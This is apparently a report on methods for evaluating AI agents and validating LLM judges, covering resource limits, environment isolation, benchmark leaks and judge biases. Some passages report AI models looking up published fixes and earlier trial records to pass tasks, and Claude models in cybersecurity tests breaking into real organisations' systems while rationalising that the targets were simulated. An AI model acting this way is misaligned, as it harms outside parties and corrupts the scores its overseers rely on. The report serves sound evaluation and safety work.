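Algorithmic errors are the most direct threat to a score. Of these, 43.3% occurred when the harness scored single items and 11.0% when it combined item scores into totals. The item-scoring errors account for about 590 reports, or 3.6% of all the issues.

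These figures count complaints, and Zhao and colleagues note that they measure how frequent a problem is, not how severe. They probably also understate silent errors, because users will notice a missing feature they need and ask for it, but may never report a wrong score that looks plausible. Assigning causes also took some judgement, and the two researchers at first agreed on only 78% of the sample.

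Only 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) can estimate the uncertainty around a score, and only five can warn users when a score drops between runs. Uncertainty estimates matter because agents' results vary a great deal. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks with three models and two scaffolds. A single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. When a harness reports one number without a range, readers can easily mistake a two-point difference for progress.

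### Time and memory limits

An agent that installs software and runs programs needs memory, processor time and enough elapsed time to finish. If it runs out of any of these, most harnesses record a failure. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measures how much this affects scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores did not match the official leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor power for each task. Anthropic's system stopped any task that exceeded that amount, even briefly, while the leaderboard's provider allowed short overruns. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the same Claude model on the same tasks under six limits, three of which appear here.

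| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only 1.6 more points, but the score rose by almost 4 because agents could use methods that need more memory. On one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing several large libraries. Under tight limits, they run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while models that write the mathematics from scratch stay within the limit. Raising the limit therefore shifts the advantage from agents that use efficient methods to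 agents that make good use of extra resources.

Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher maximum for each task. For Terminal-Bench, it suggests a maximum of three times the recommended amount, because the rise in score up to that point was within the noise. The rise may still not be zero, and two points can decide a place on a leaderboard. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than three points unless the set-ups are documented and match. The effect also depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten attempts at each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

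Time limits can matter more. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the corrected version, were timeouts. The share ranged from 18% with Google's scaffold Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, although the models also differed. A timeout is a fair failure if speed is part of the test, but it doesn't show that the agent would have failed with more time.

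To tell these cases apart, evaluators can record why each attempt ended, then rerun those that hit a limit, giving them more time or memory. They can also check that each task can be completed within its limits. Buchanan and colleagues raised limits that were too tight, generally to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. It is also useful to run the evaluation at several times of day. Anthropic noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates varied with the hour, probably because the model responded more slowly at busy times.

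Some tasks may not run. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. Readers need to know how many tasks are missing, because a model that scores 70% on 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

### Leftover state and changed websites

Each trial should start from a clean environment. Leftover files or a full disk can make several trials fail for the same reason, so their results are no longer independent. Leftovers can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining records of earlier trials. Zhu and colleagues found that the database benchmark BIRD neither protects its database from changes nor resets it between runs, so one agent's edit could alter the next agent's results.

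A simple control is to run the reference solution and then a null agent on the same task and machine. If the null agent passes there but fails the same task in a new environment, something from the first run has carried over. Another useful check is to run the tasks in a different order, which shouldn't affect the score.

OSWorld tests agents that operate a desktop computer, and some of its tasks use live websites, which resetting the machine does not restore. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked because websites had changed their layout, addresses or functions after the benchmark's release. In many cases the grader checked for parts of a page that no longer existed. The researchers report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in that section. Thirteen out of 46 is also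 28%, so the estimate is correct only if the agent would have passed every broken task. Epoch AI counts 361 tasks in the whole benchmark, so these 13 could lower an overall score by at most 3.6 percentage points.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes a much larger repair. The maintainers had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before the first release, but about ten people then needed roughly two months to deal with over 300 reported problems. Some websites had started to block automated visitors, and another had removed the download option that a task required. Other problems were timing faults, such as a set-up script that tried to move the cursor in a document before the word processor had finished opening.

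XLANG Lab made OSWorld's set-up wait for each program, replaced some websites, and changed some graders to check a page's address instead of its structure. It also marked tasks that were likely to change again. But Epoch AI warns that continual updates to OSWorld's instructions make it hard to compare scores from different dates.

Evaluators can detect many of these changes by rerunning the reference solutions before each evaluation. Buchanan and colleagues relied on this check for Terminal-Bench because cheaper AI auditors often disagreed about which tasks had changed. The check won't detect a broken page that agents need but the reference solution never visits. Using saved copies of web pages avoids the problem but makes the task less realistic.

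### Testing isolation before a run

An environment is isolated if the agent can reach everything the task allows and nothing else. The agent must not be able to reach reference solutions or hidden tests, and its network access must be as restricted as the evaluators assume. According to Zhu and colleagues, KernelBench was not properly isolated because it left correct answers in memory that an agent's program could read.

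Evaluators can test both boundaries before running a model. They run a small program in the agent's environment that tries to read a marker file stored with the answers and to contact an outside server they control. Both attempts should fail. A broken program would also fail, so they need a positive control. With the restrictions off, the same program should reach both the file and the server.

Leaks are a particular risk for benchmarks built from public projects, because the original fixes are public too. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports tests by Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool. Cursor ran SWE-Bench Pro in its usual harness, then in a stricter one that hid the project's history and allowed network access only for installing software.

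| Model | Usual harness | Stricter harness | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Under 1 point |

The leaks also affected rankings. Jain lists results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. In the stricter harness, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting rose from 15th to eighth.

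An AI auditor judged that Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-Bench Pro, which would be about 55% of all tasks. Since the score fell by only 14 points, the model could evidently solve most of those tasks without the published fix. A pass in which the model looked up the answer doesn't show whether it could have solved the task without it. The original score of 87% was also suspicious because OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

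Some of the drop may have other causes. The stricter harness blocked ordinary documentation as well as published fixes, which would make honest work harder. Cursor also used old copies of the environments, from before SWE-bench's maintainers closed one of the leaks. The company has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative, but its own model had the largest drop.

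### Cybersecurity tests that reached the internet

If a test environment is not properly isolated, the test can also harm people outside it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional organisation's computers. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests, had left the environments connected to the internet.

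A review of 141,006 runs found six in which models had entered the systems of three real organisations. In one incident, 15 real systems ran malicious software that a model had published. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which the first review had missed, bringing the total to seven runs.

The connection was already open, so the models did not have to break out of anything. A test program that tried to contact an outside server before the first trial would probably have revealed the fault. Anthropic said in its July account that careful validation of all internet access paths would have helped reveal the problem sooner. In its September assessment, it went further, saying it believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

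Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its new rules require outside testers to check the environment's isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, because agents often look for a way round an impossible one. Prompts should state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims ("You do not have internet access"). A false claim of this kind gives the model a reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise.

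In July, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In September, it changed its view, concluding that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and had acted recklessly, pursuing the task even when it could cause harm. The company said it should not have relied on the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they believed.

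To test this, researchers restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the environment was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often. A third model, used only for internal research, had originally stopped once it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most of the restarted runs.

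Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to avoid oversight. It was studying its own products, and it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. The later models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not predict what they would do on a real network.

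### Comparing scaffolds and harness versions

To compare two scaffolds, evaluators should run the same model on the same tasks, with the same limits and grader. Suppose the two scaffolds attempt 100 tasks. Both pass 45, only the first passes another 15, only the second passes another 7, and both fail the remaining 33. The scores are 60% and 52%. If b is the number of tasks that only the first passes, c the number that only the second passes, and n the total, the difference is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about

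√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here the difference is 8 points with a standard error of 4.6, so the 95% range runs from about −1 to 17. The two scaffolds could be equally good. If each scaffold had attempted a different set of 100 tasks, the standard error would have been 7.0. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces the error further, which is worthwhile given the variation that Bjarnason and colleagues found between single runs.

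Comparing scaffolds at a single time limit can mislead. Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the company's own scaffold, Codex, and in Terminus-2, a basic scaffold from Terminal-Bench's developers. At the standard time limit, the model scored about 20 points higher in Codex. When the limit was 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex had mainly helped the models finish in time.

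If only the parser or grader has changed, evaluators can compare two versions of a harness by running saved outputs through both, without using the model again, and trace every changed verdict to a deliberate edit. Changes to the prompts, tasks or environment require new runs. Buchanan and colleagues tested 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1, and the rankings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.958. But individual scores changed by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places, so evaluators should always report the benchmark version with a score.

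### One scaffold for all models, or each model's own

Many leaderboards run every model in the same scaffold, so that every model gets the same tools and instructions and other researchers can repeat the test. However, the same scaffold can suit one model better than another. On CORE-Bench, different models did best in different scaffolds. A leaderboard that ran GPT-5.4 only in Terminus-2, at the standard time limit, would put it about 20 points below its score in Codex.

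The alternative is to run each model in its native scaffold, usually the one its developer sells. Epoch AI argues that measuring the most advanced abilities requires using leading products such as Claude Code, but notes that this makes results harder to reproduce. A developer may update its product between two tests. The test also compares whole products, so a higher score may come from better software around an equally good model.

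The choice of scaffold should depend on the claim. A shared scaffold is suitable for comparing models under the same conditions. But a low score in a shared scaffold is weak evidence that a model can't do something dangerous, because the model might succeed with better tools. To support that claim, evaluators need to try the strongest scaffold they can find or build. If they adjust scaffolds for individual models, they should put similar effort into each one. They should also make those adjustments using different tasks from those in the final test, because otherwise the score may reflect how well the scaffold fits those particular tasks.

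## Testing an LLM judge against human labels

A program can grade an answer only if the programmer can anticipate the form of a correct answer. For essays, advice and long explanations, evaluators often use an LLM judge, a language model that reads each output and grades it. A judge can recognise a correct answer in any wording, but it can also accept a wrong one.

WebArena, which tests agents on websites, uses an LLM judge for some of its tasks. In one task, the agent must work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's Logan airport. The answer key gives 63 minutes. Zhu and colleagues found that the judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53. A program that added the two numbers and compared the total with 63 would have rejected it.

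Measuring how often a judge is wrong requires comparing a sample of its verdicts with human labels. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) made this comparison for several judges of web agents, though not for WebArena's own judge. When a GPT-4o judge reported that a Llama 3.3 agent had succeeded at a WebArena task, the human label matched only 69.9% of the time, so about three in ten reported successes were false passes.

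A newer benchmark, *WebArena-Pro* (2026), tested three candidate judges before choosing one. People labeled every rubric item in 300 runs, one by each of six agents on each of 50 tasks. The judges agreed with 89.5% to 90.6% of those labels. The benchmark uses Qwen 3.6-27B, which is cheap to run and has public weights, so nobody can change the judge later without being noticed.

### Writing the rubric and collecting labels

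Validation starts with the rubric, the written rules for each verdict. Two people who apply it separately should usually agree, which is hard if the rules conflict. In *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026), a judge compared each answer with an expert's and scored it from 0 to 5. Under the judge's instructions, a score of 3 or more means the answer covers the core teaching points, but an answer that misses one core idea can also get a 3.

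A trial round of labelling can expose conflicts like this. In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026), two people marked student projects, discussed each disagreement and added detail to the rubric.

The next step is to choose outputs to label from every model the judge will grade, including easy and hard tasks and the full range of scores. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow the norms of research integrity, took 200 responses for each of five ways of phrasing a request. People agreed least with one another and with the judges on responses to requests with a hidden purpose. A sample with few of those responses would have made the judges look more reliable.

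Evaluators often balance the sample by the judge's verdicts so that it includes enough fails, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose a judge passes 800 of 1,000 outputs and fails 200. People label 100 from each group and find that 95 of the passed outputs and 20 of the failed ones are correct. Without weighting, the judge passed 95 of the 115 correct outputs, a sensitivity of 83%. But each labelled pass represents eight outputs and each labelled fail only two, so the weighted sensitivity is 760/800, or 95%. Weighting also lowers specificity, the share of wrong outputs that the judge fails, from 94% to 80%.

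At least two people should label each output separately, without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the model. A labeller who has seen a plausible verdict may go along with it. The evaluators measure how much the labellers agree, then settle the disagreements by discussion or with a third person. They should keep the original labels, which show which outputs were disputed.

The evaluators then split the labelled outputs into two parts. They use the first part to revise the judge's prompt and don't use the second until the prompt is final. The error rates they report should come only from the second part.

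### Agreement, kappa and the two error rates

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the human label match. It can be high by chance when most labels are the same. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement. The expected agreement, pₑ, is how often the two would match if each kept the same number of passes and fails but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

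The table shows two invented sets of 100 outputs, each with 90% agreement.

| | Half the outputs correct | Nearly all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person and judge both pass | 45 | 89 |
| Person passes, judge fails | 5 | 5 |
| Person fails, judge passes | 5 | 5 |
| Person and judge both fail | 45 | 1 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Specificity | 90% | 17% |

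In the right-hand column, the person and the judge each pass 94 outputs, so pₑ is 0.94² + 0.06², or 0.887, and kappa is only 0.11. A judge that passed every output would have agreed with the person 94% of the time.

The kappa in that column indicates a problem, and the specificity shows that the judge catches only one in six wrong outputs. Kappa also changes with the share of outputs that are correct, even if the judge stays the same. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 when half the outputs are correct and 0.43 when 95% are. Sensitivity and specificity don't depend on that share in this way, and evaluators can use them to correct a reported score. They can still change if the errors become harder to spot, as may happen when the outputs come from a stronger model.

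A judge can agree well with human labels overall and still be wrong in most cases of one kind. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a judge to decide whether generated medical text attributed a sensitive diagnosis to a patient. A person who labelled 300 texts without seeing the verdicts agreed with the judge on 85.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.72. A kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 is commonly called "substantial" agreement. The disagreements led to a review of 1,084 verdicts on model outputs where the judge had reported a diagnosis from symptoms alone. The reviewer overturned 890 of them, or 82%.

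Estimating a judge's specificity requires enough wrong outputs, however large the whole sample is. If a judge rejects 27 of 30 wrong outputs, its estimated specificity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%.

### When people disagree about the right label

Human labels contain mistakes too, and these limit how good a judge can appear. Suppose two people each give the correct verdict 90% of the time and err independently. They will agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of outputs. A perfect judge would match either person only 90% of the time. Using the majority verdict of three such people as the label would raise that limit to 97%.

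This assumes that a correct verdict exists. If people disagree because they value different things in an essay, a majority vote identifies the more common view but doesn't make the other view wrong. Validation can then show at most that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI, supports such a claim about its judge. Two people labelled each of 90 responses, and the judge's kappa with them was 0.71, within 0.05 of their kappa with each other.

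*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) measured the human limit on agreement by comparing each rater with the average of the others. On ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, raters matched that average only 51.4% of the time. Nearly half of the final labels fell exactly between two levels before rounding. Rounding halves up made one judge, Perplexity's Decider, seem to mark 0.46 levels too low, while rounding them down almost eliminated the difference. An evaluator who reported only the first figure would attribute to the judge a difference that depends largely on the rounding rule.

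### Tuning on one part and testing on another

Revising a prompt until it matches the labels will make the judge look better than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on 100 labelled outputs, and every prompt would match the human labels 80% of the time in the long run. Each measured result has a standard error of 4 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 87% by luck. Testing all the prompts on the same outputs correlates their errors, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

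Van Mullem and colleagues tuned and tested their judge on the same 100 answers. One expert scored the answers, and the researchers revised the prompt until the judge's scores stopped getting closer to the expert's. With the final prompt, the judge gave the expert's exact score in 55% of cases and came within one point in 92%. Its weighted kappa, which treats a one-point difference as a smaller error than a three-point one, was 0.655. Agreement on new answers is probably lower, because the prompt was tuned to fit these.

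Hughes and Alexander did divide their 40 student projects, each marked by two people out of 45 points, into a training set and a test set. They revised the judge's prompts and settings on the training set but ran the final comparison on all 40 projects. The result, a total mark within 10% of the human one, therefore again includes projects used for tuning. The test set alone would have given a fairer figure.

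The judge also marked each project ten times, and its totals varied with a standard deviation of only 1.2 points. This shows that its marks are repeatable, but they could still be wrong, and a second judge gave lower ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main judge, gave the student projects an average of 25.4 points, while GPT-5.2 gave them 20.3. The two ranked the projects similarly, with a correlation of 0.85, and the paper describes the results as consistent.

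The five-point gap matters for the paper's main conclusion that the top models perform like good undergraduates. The best AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 38, just above the 36-point cutoff between a B+ and an A−. If GPT-5.2 had marked the AI projects five points lower as well, none of the models would have reached 36.

Each study also used its judge on a kind of work missing from its labelled sample. Hughes and Alexander validated their judge on student projects, then used it to grade projects written by AI. Van Mullem and colleagues validated theirs on answers written by AI, but also used it to grade teachers' answers. The teachers averaged 2.9 out of 5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.3, so the researchers concluded that the model outperformed typical teachers. That lead would disappear if the judge scored short human replies 0.4 points lower than the expert would.

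*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) followed the procedure more closely. The researchers labelled 540 outputs for tuning and another 108 for testing, with the judge's scores and the model names hidden. They tuned the prompt with one model, then compared five judges on both sets and chose Kimi K3. If the test labels influenced that choice, Kimi K3's result on them is slightly inflated, but less than if the researchers had used them to choose among dozens of prompt revisions. Once evaluators revise a prompt in response to the test results, they need new labels for the next test.

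### One expert, one model, one condition

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) studied whether models warn users that a correlation doesn't prove a cause. Four models each gave 60 answers to requests for academic analysis and 60 to requests for business advice. Claude Opus 4.7, itself one of the four models, scored all 480 answers from 0 to 3, and a score of 2 or more counted as cautious. The share of cautious answers was 92% to 100% in the academic condition and 7% to 18% in the business condition.

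Okumura checked the judge by scoring 50 answers without seeing its scores. Their scores matched on 90% of the answers (kappa 0.786) and never differed by more than one point. But all 50 answers came from Opus 4.7 in the business condition, one of eight combinations of model and condition. The judge had rated only 11 of the 60 answers in that group as cautious, so the check included few high scores, while the academic results consist almost entirely of high scores. The check also can't show whether the judge scores its own answers differently from other models' answers, because it included no answers from other models.

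The main effect is so large that moderate errors by the judge would not remove it, but smaller findings are more vulnerable to such errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro was cautious in 7% of its business answers and Opus 4.7 in 18%, and a judge that was slightly harsher on Gemini could create much of that gap. Okumura acknowledges that the validation doesn't cover every model and condition, and reports no significant difference between the models. Spreading the same 50 labels over all eight groups, about six in each, would have tested the judge better, and a second expert would have shown how much experts disagree about the scores.

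### Order, length and severity

Random errors mostly add noise to a score, while systematic ones push it in a particular direction. In one common systematic error, a judge's choice between two answers depends on which comes first.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to compare pairs of answers in both orders. In some pairs, both answers were of similar quality and came from models other than the judge. The researchers designated one answer in each of these pairs and recorded how often the judge chose it both times. If the designated answers are no better on average than the others, doubling that rate estimates how often the judge chose the same answer in both orders.

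| Judge | Chose the designated answer both times | Estimated share of choices that survived the swap |
|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 43.4% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.2% | 84% |
| Grok-4-Fast | 33.7% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.1% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.5% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.7% | 1% |

A judge that chose at random would pick the same answer in both orders for half of the pairs. Llama 3.2 3B did so for about 1%, so it was almost certainly choosing by position. DeepSeek-R1's low figure could also be partly due to replies without a usable choice, which the calculation counts as inconsistent. Pairs of equal quality are the hardest to judge, and most judges would be more consistent on pairs with a clear winner. Evaluators can limit position bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie.

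Judges may also prefer longer answers, but this is harder to prove because longer answers are sometimes better. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges, found that one, Skywork, did not share the others' length bias, and warns that overall accuracy can hide such differences. A direct test is to add true but irrelevant sentences to an answer and see whether its score rises. Evaluators can also report error rates separately for short and long answers. Van Mullem and colleagues could have done this easily, because half of their 100 answers came from a run with no length limit and half from a run with instructions to keep answers short.

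A judge can also be consistently too strict or too lenient. On ELLIPSE, people gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of their ratings, while each of the three LLM judges that Rao and Callison-Burch tested did so in at most 4.2%. Uniform strictness lowers every score but doesn't change the ranking. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, however, the judges of fluency were stricter than people by 0.50 and 0.72 points on average, and the gap varied by language. Differences in scores between languages would therefore partly reflect how strict the judge was in each language.

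### Preference for a judge's own answers

A judge that favours its own model's answers would distort any ranking that includes that model. But a high score for its own answers isn't proof of bias, because those answers may be better.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two by comparing answers of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first scored every model's answers to 100 everyday requests from 0 to 10. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders. The researchers defined self-preference as

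β = ρ_own − ρ_other

where ρ_own is how often a judge chose its own answer both times, and ρ_other is how often it chose a designated answer both times when both answers came from other models.

LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for itself, at 31 points (74.1% − 43.4%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against itself, at −23 points (19.3% − 42.2%). Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to zero. One of those three, Llama 3.2 3B, scored close to zero only because it chose by position and almost never picked the same answer twice.

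Two other language models determined which answers counted as equal in quality. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the limit for calling two answers equal, though a check against human experts on deliberately close cases found 79.8% agreement. The subtraction also leaves some other preferences in place, although the paper suggests it removes them all. If a judge gives higher scores to answers with bullet points and its own answers are full of them, β will be positive even though the judge would reward anyone's bullet points just as much. The effect on a leaderboard score is the same whether the judge favors its own answers or their formatting.

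Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, examined a different explanation for apparent self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, and so may vote for a wrong one whoever wrote it. The researchers took cases where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model, measured how likely the judge was to vote for that, and counted only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

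They applied this control to four earlier studies. On average, it removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. Llama 3.1 8B had voted for its own inferior answers 33.5% of the time on a reading test, but it voted for other models' inferior answers even more often. For Qwen2.5 32B on open-ended requests, measured self-preference fell from 22.3% to 11.9 percentage points but was still statistically significant.

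Later studies also disagree. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found that apparent self-preference disappeared after it controlled for other differences between the answers. Labels stating who had written an answer did bias the scores, which is a good reason to hide model names. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank one another's answers to medical questions, and every judge favoured its own. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges did, and knowing which model wrote the answer did not explain the gap.

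These studies measure different things. The medical study compared each judge's ranking with other judges' rankings, so its measure of self-preference includes any preference for the judge's own style. Tighter controls remove some of that effect. The direction of the bias also varies between judges, so evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a standard amount. The safest choice is a judge from a model family that isn't being ranked. Related models may also favour one another, but the evidence is thin. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), nine of 12 pairings of Qwen-based models showed a preference, but if each pairing had an even chance of showing one, nine or more would do so about 7% of the time.

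If no unrelated judge is good enough, evaluators can change what they ask the judge. Yang and colleagues had judges choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, so most of it remained.

### Prompts and scales

A validation applies to a particular prompt and scale as well as a particular model. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six models rate the same 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher.

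| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Open-ended conversation | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale gave the best overall agreement, but its lead over 0–100 is small, and each type of item had only 25 examples. Agreement varied much more between item types than between these two scales. An evaluator who relied on the overall agreement of 0.853 would badly overestimate how well these judges grade summaries. Panel reliability on the summaries was 0.930 for people and 0.573 for the models, so disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the judges' poor results there.

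The wording of the question also affects how often a judge agrees with human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Jev matched the human label for single turns of a conversation 56.2% of the time when it had to choose a label, and 66.7% of the time when it had to place the same turns on an ordered scale with no option to abstain.

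*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) shows that a prompt can lower a judge's agreement with people on one type of case while overall agreement stays high. The judges scored whether two database records describe the same thing, and their scores correlated with people's at 0.86 to 0.92. But when the prompt revealed the expected label, the correlation for true matches fell to between 0.23 and 0.41, while for non-matches it stayed at 0.78 or above. Any change to the model, prompt, scale or input format therefore calls for a new run on the labelled test outputs, which takes little work once the labels exist.

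### Why a panel of judges helps less than expected

Combining several judges reduces errors less when the judges make the same mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 90%, of the time. If half of each judge's errors fall on outputs that all three get wrong, the figure drops to 87%. If all their errors fall on the same outputs, the panel is right 80% of the time, the same as a single judge, and costs three times as much.

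Rao and Callison-Burch found that real judges are often wrong on the same questions. They gave 5,003 rating questions from seven benchmarks to three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and to two models of a different kind, Jev and the Decider. They then checked how the LLM judges had answered the questions behind Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded ratings. Of the LLM judges' 252 verdicts on these questions, 96.0% matched Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often.

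Panels did no better than this would suggest. Taking the median verdict never gave a statistically clear improvement over the most accurate single judge.

Some of these shared errors may not be errors. Where several people had rated the output, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident mistakes were on items the raters disagreed on. The researchers also wrote the rubrics that the judges read, and these may have left out conventions that the original raters followed. Either would explain why all the judges differ from the labels in the same way. But a panel would be no more useful in either case, because it would still miss whatever the labels record.

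The judges agreed with one another more than with people on all seven sets. For the helpfulness of chatbot replies, weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels. High agreement between two LLM judges is therefore poor evidence that either is right. A panel of models from several companies can still dilute one model's preference for its own answers, which is a better reason to use a panel than agreement among its judges.

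### Benchmarks for judges

Several benchmarks test judges directly. JudgeBench asks the judge to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to a difficult question with a checkable answer. Most of RewardBench 2 asks the judge to pick the best of four responses. AgentRewardBench compares the judge's verdicts with human reviews of complete agent runs.

Labels based on checkable answers avoid disputes between raters, but they test only whether a judge can recognise a correct answer. A judge that does this well may still be too strict with essays or prefer long ones. A judge's score also depends on which verdicts are counted. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes a system in which several models check a judge's verdicts. The system raised precision on JudgeBench by over 15%, partly by discarding verdicts that the checkers rated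 poorly, which isn't possible in an evaluation that has to grade every output.

A judge's results on one task are also a poor guide to its results on another. The table shows the share of human labels that each of three current judges matched in Rao and Callison-Burch's tests.

| Outputs being judged | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry answers | 77.8% | 76.1% | 79.2% |
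| Chatbot replies about health | 70.4% | 79.6% | 76.4% |
| Long answers to general questions | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% |
| Chatbot replies rated for qualities such as helpfulness | 39.2% | 54.6% | 46.8% |
| Learners' essays | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% |

The rows have different numbers of possible ratings, so only comparisons within a row are fair. Each judge comes first in at least one row. For the replies rated on helpfulness and similar qualities, a simple baseline that always guesses the same ratings would match 60.0% of the labels, more than any of the three judges. For the long answers, one that uses only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the text would match 68.1%.

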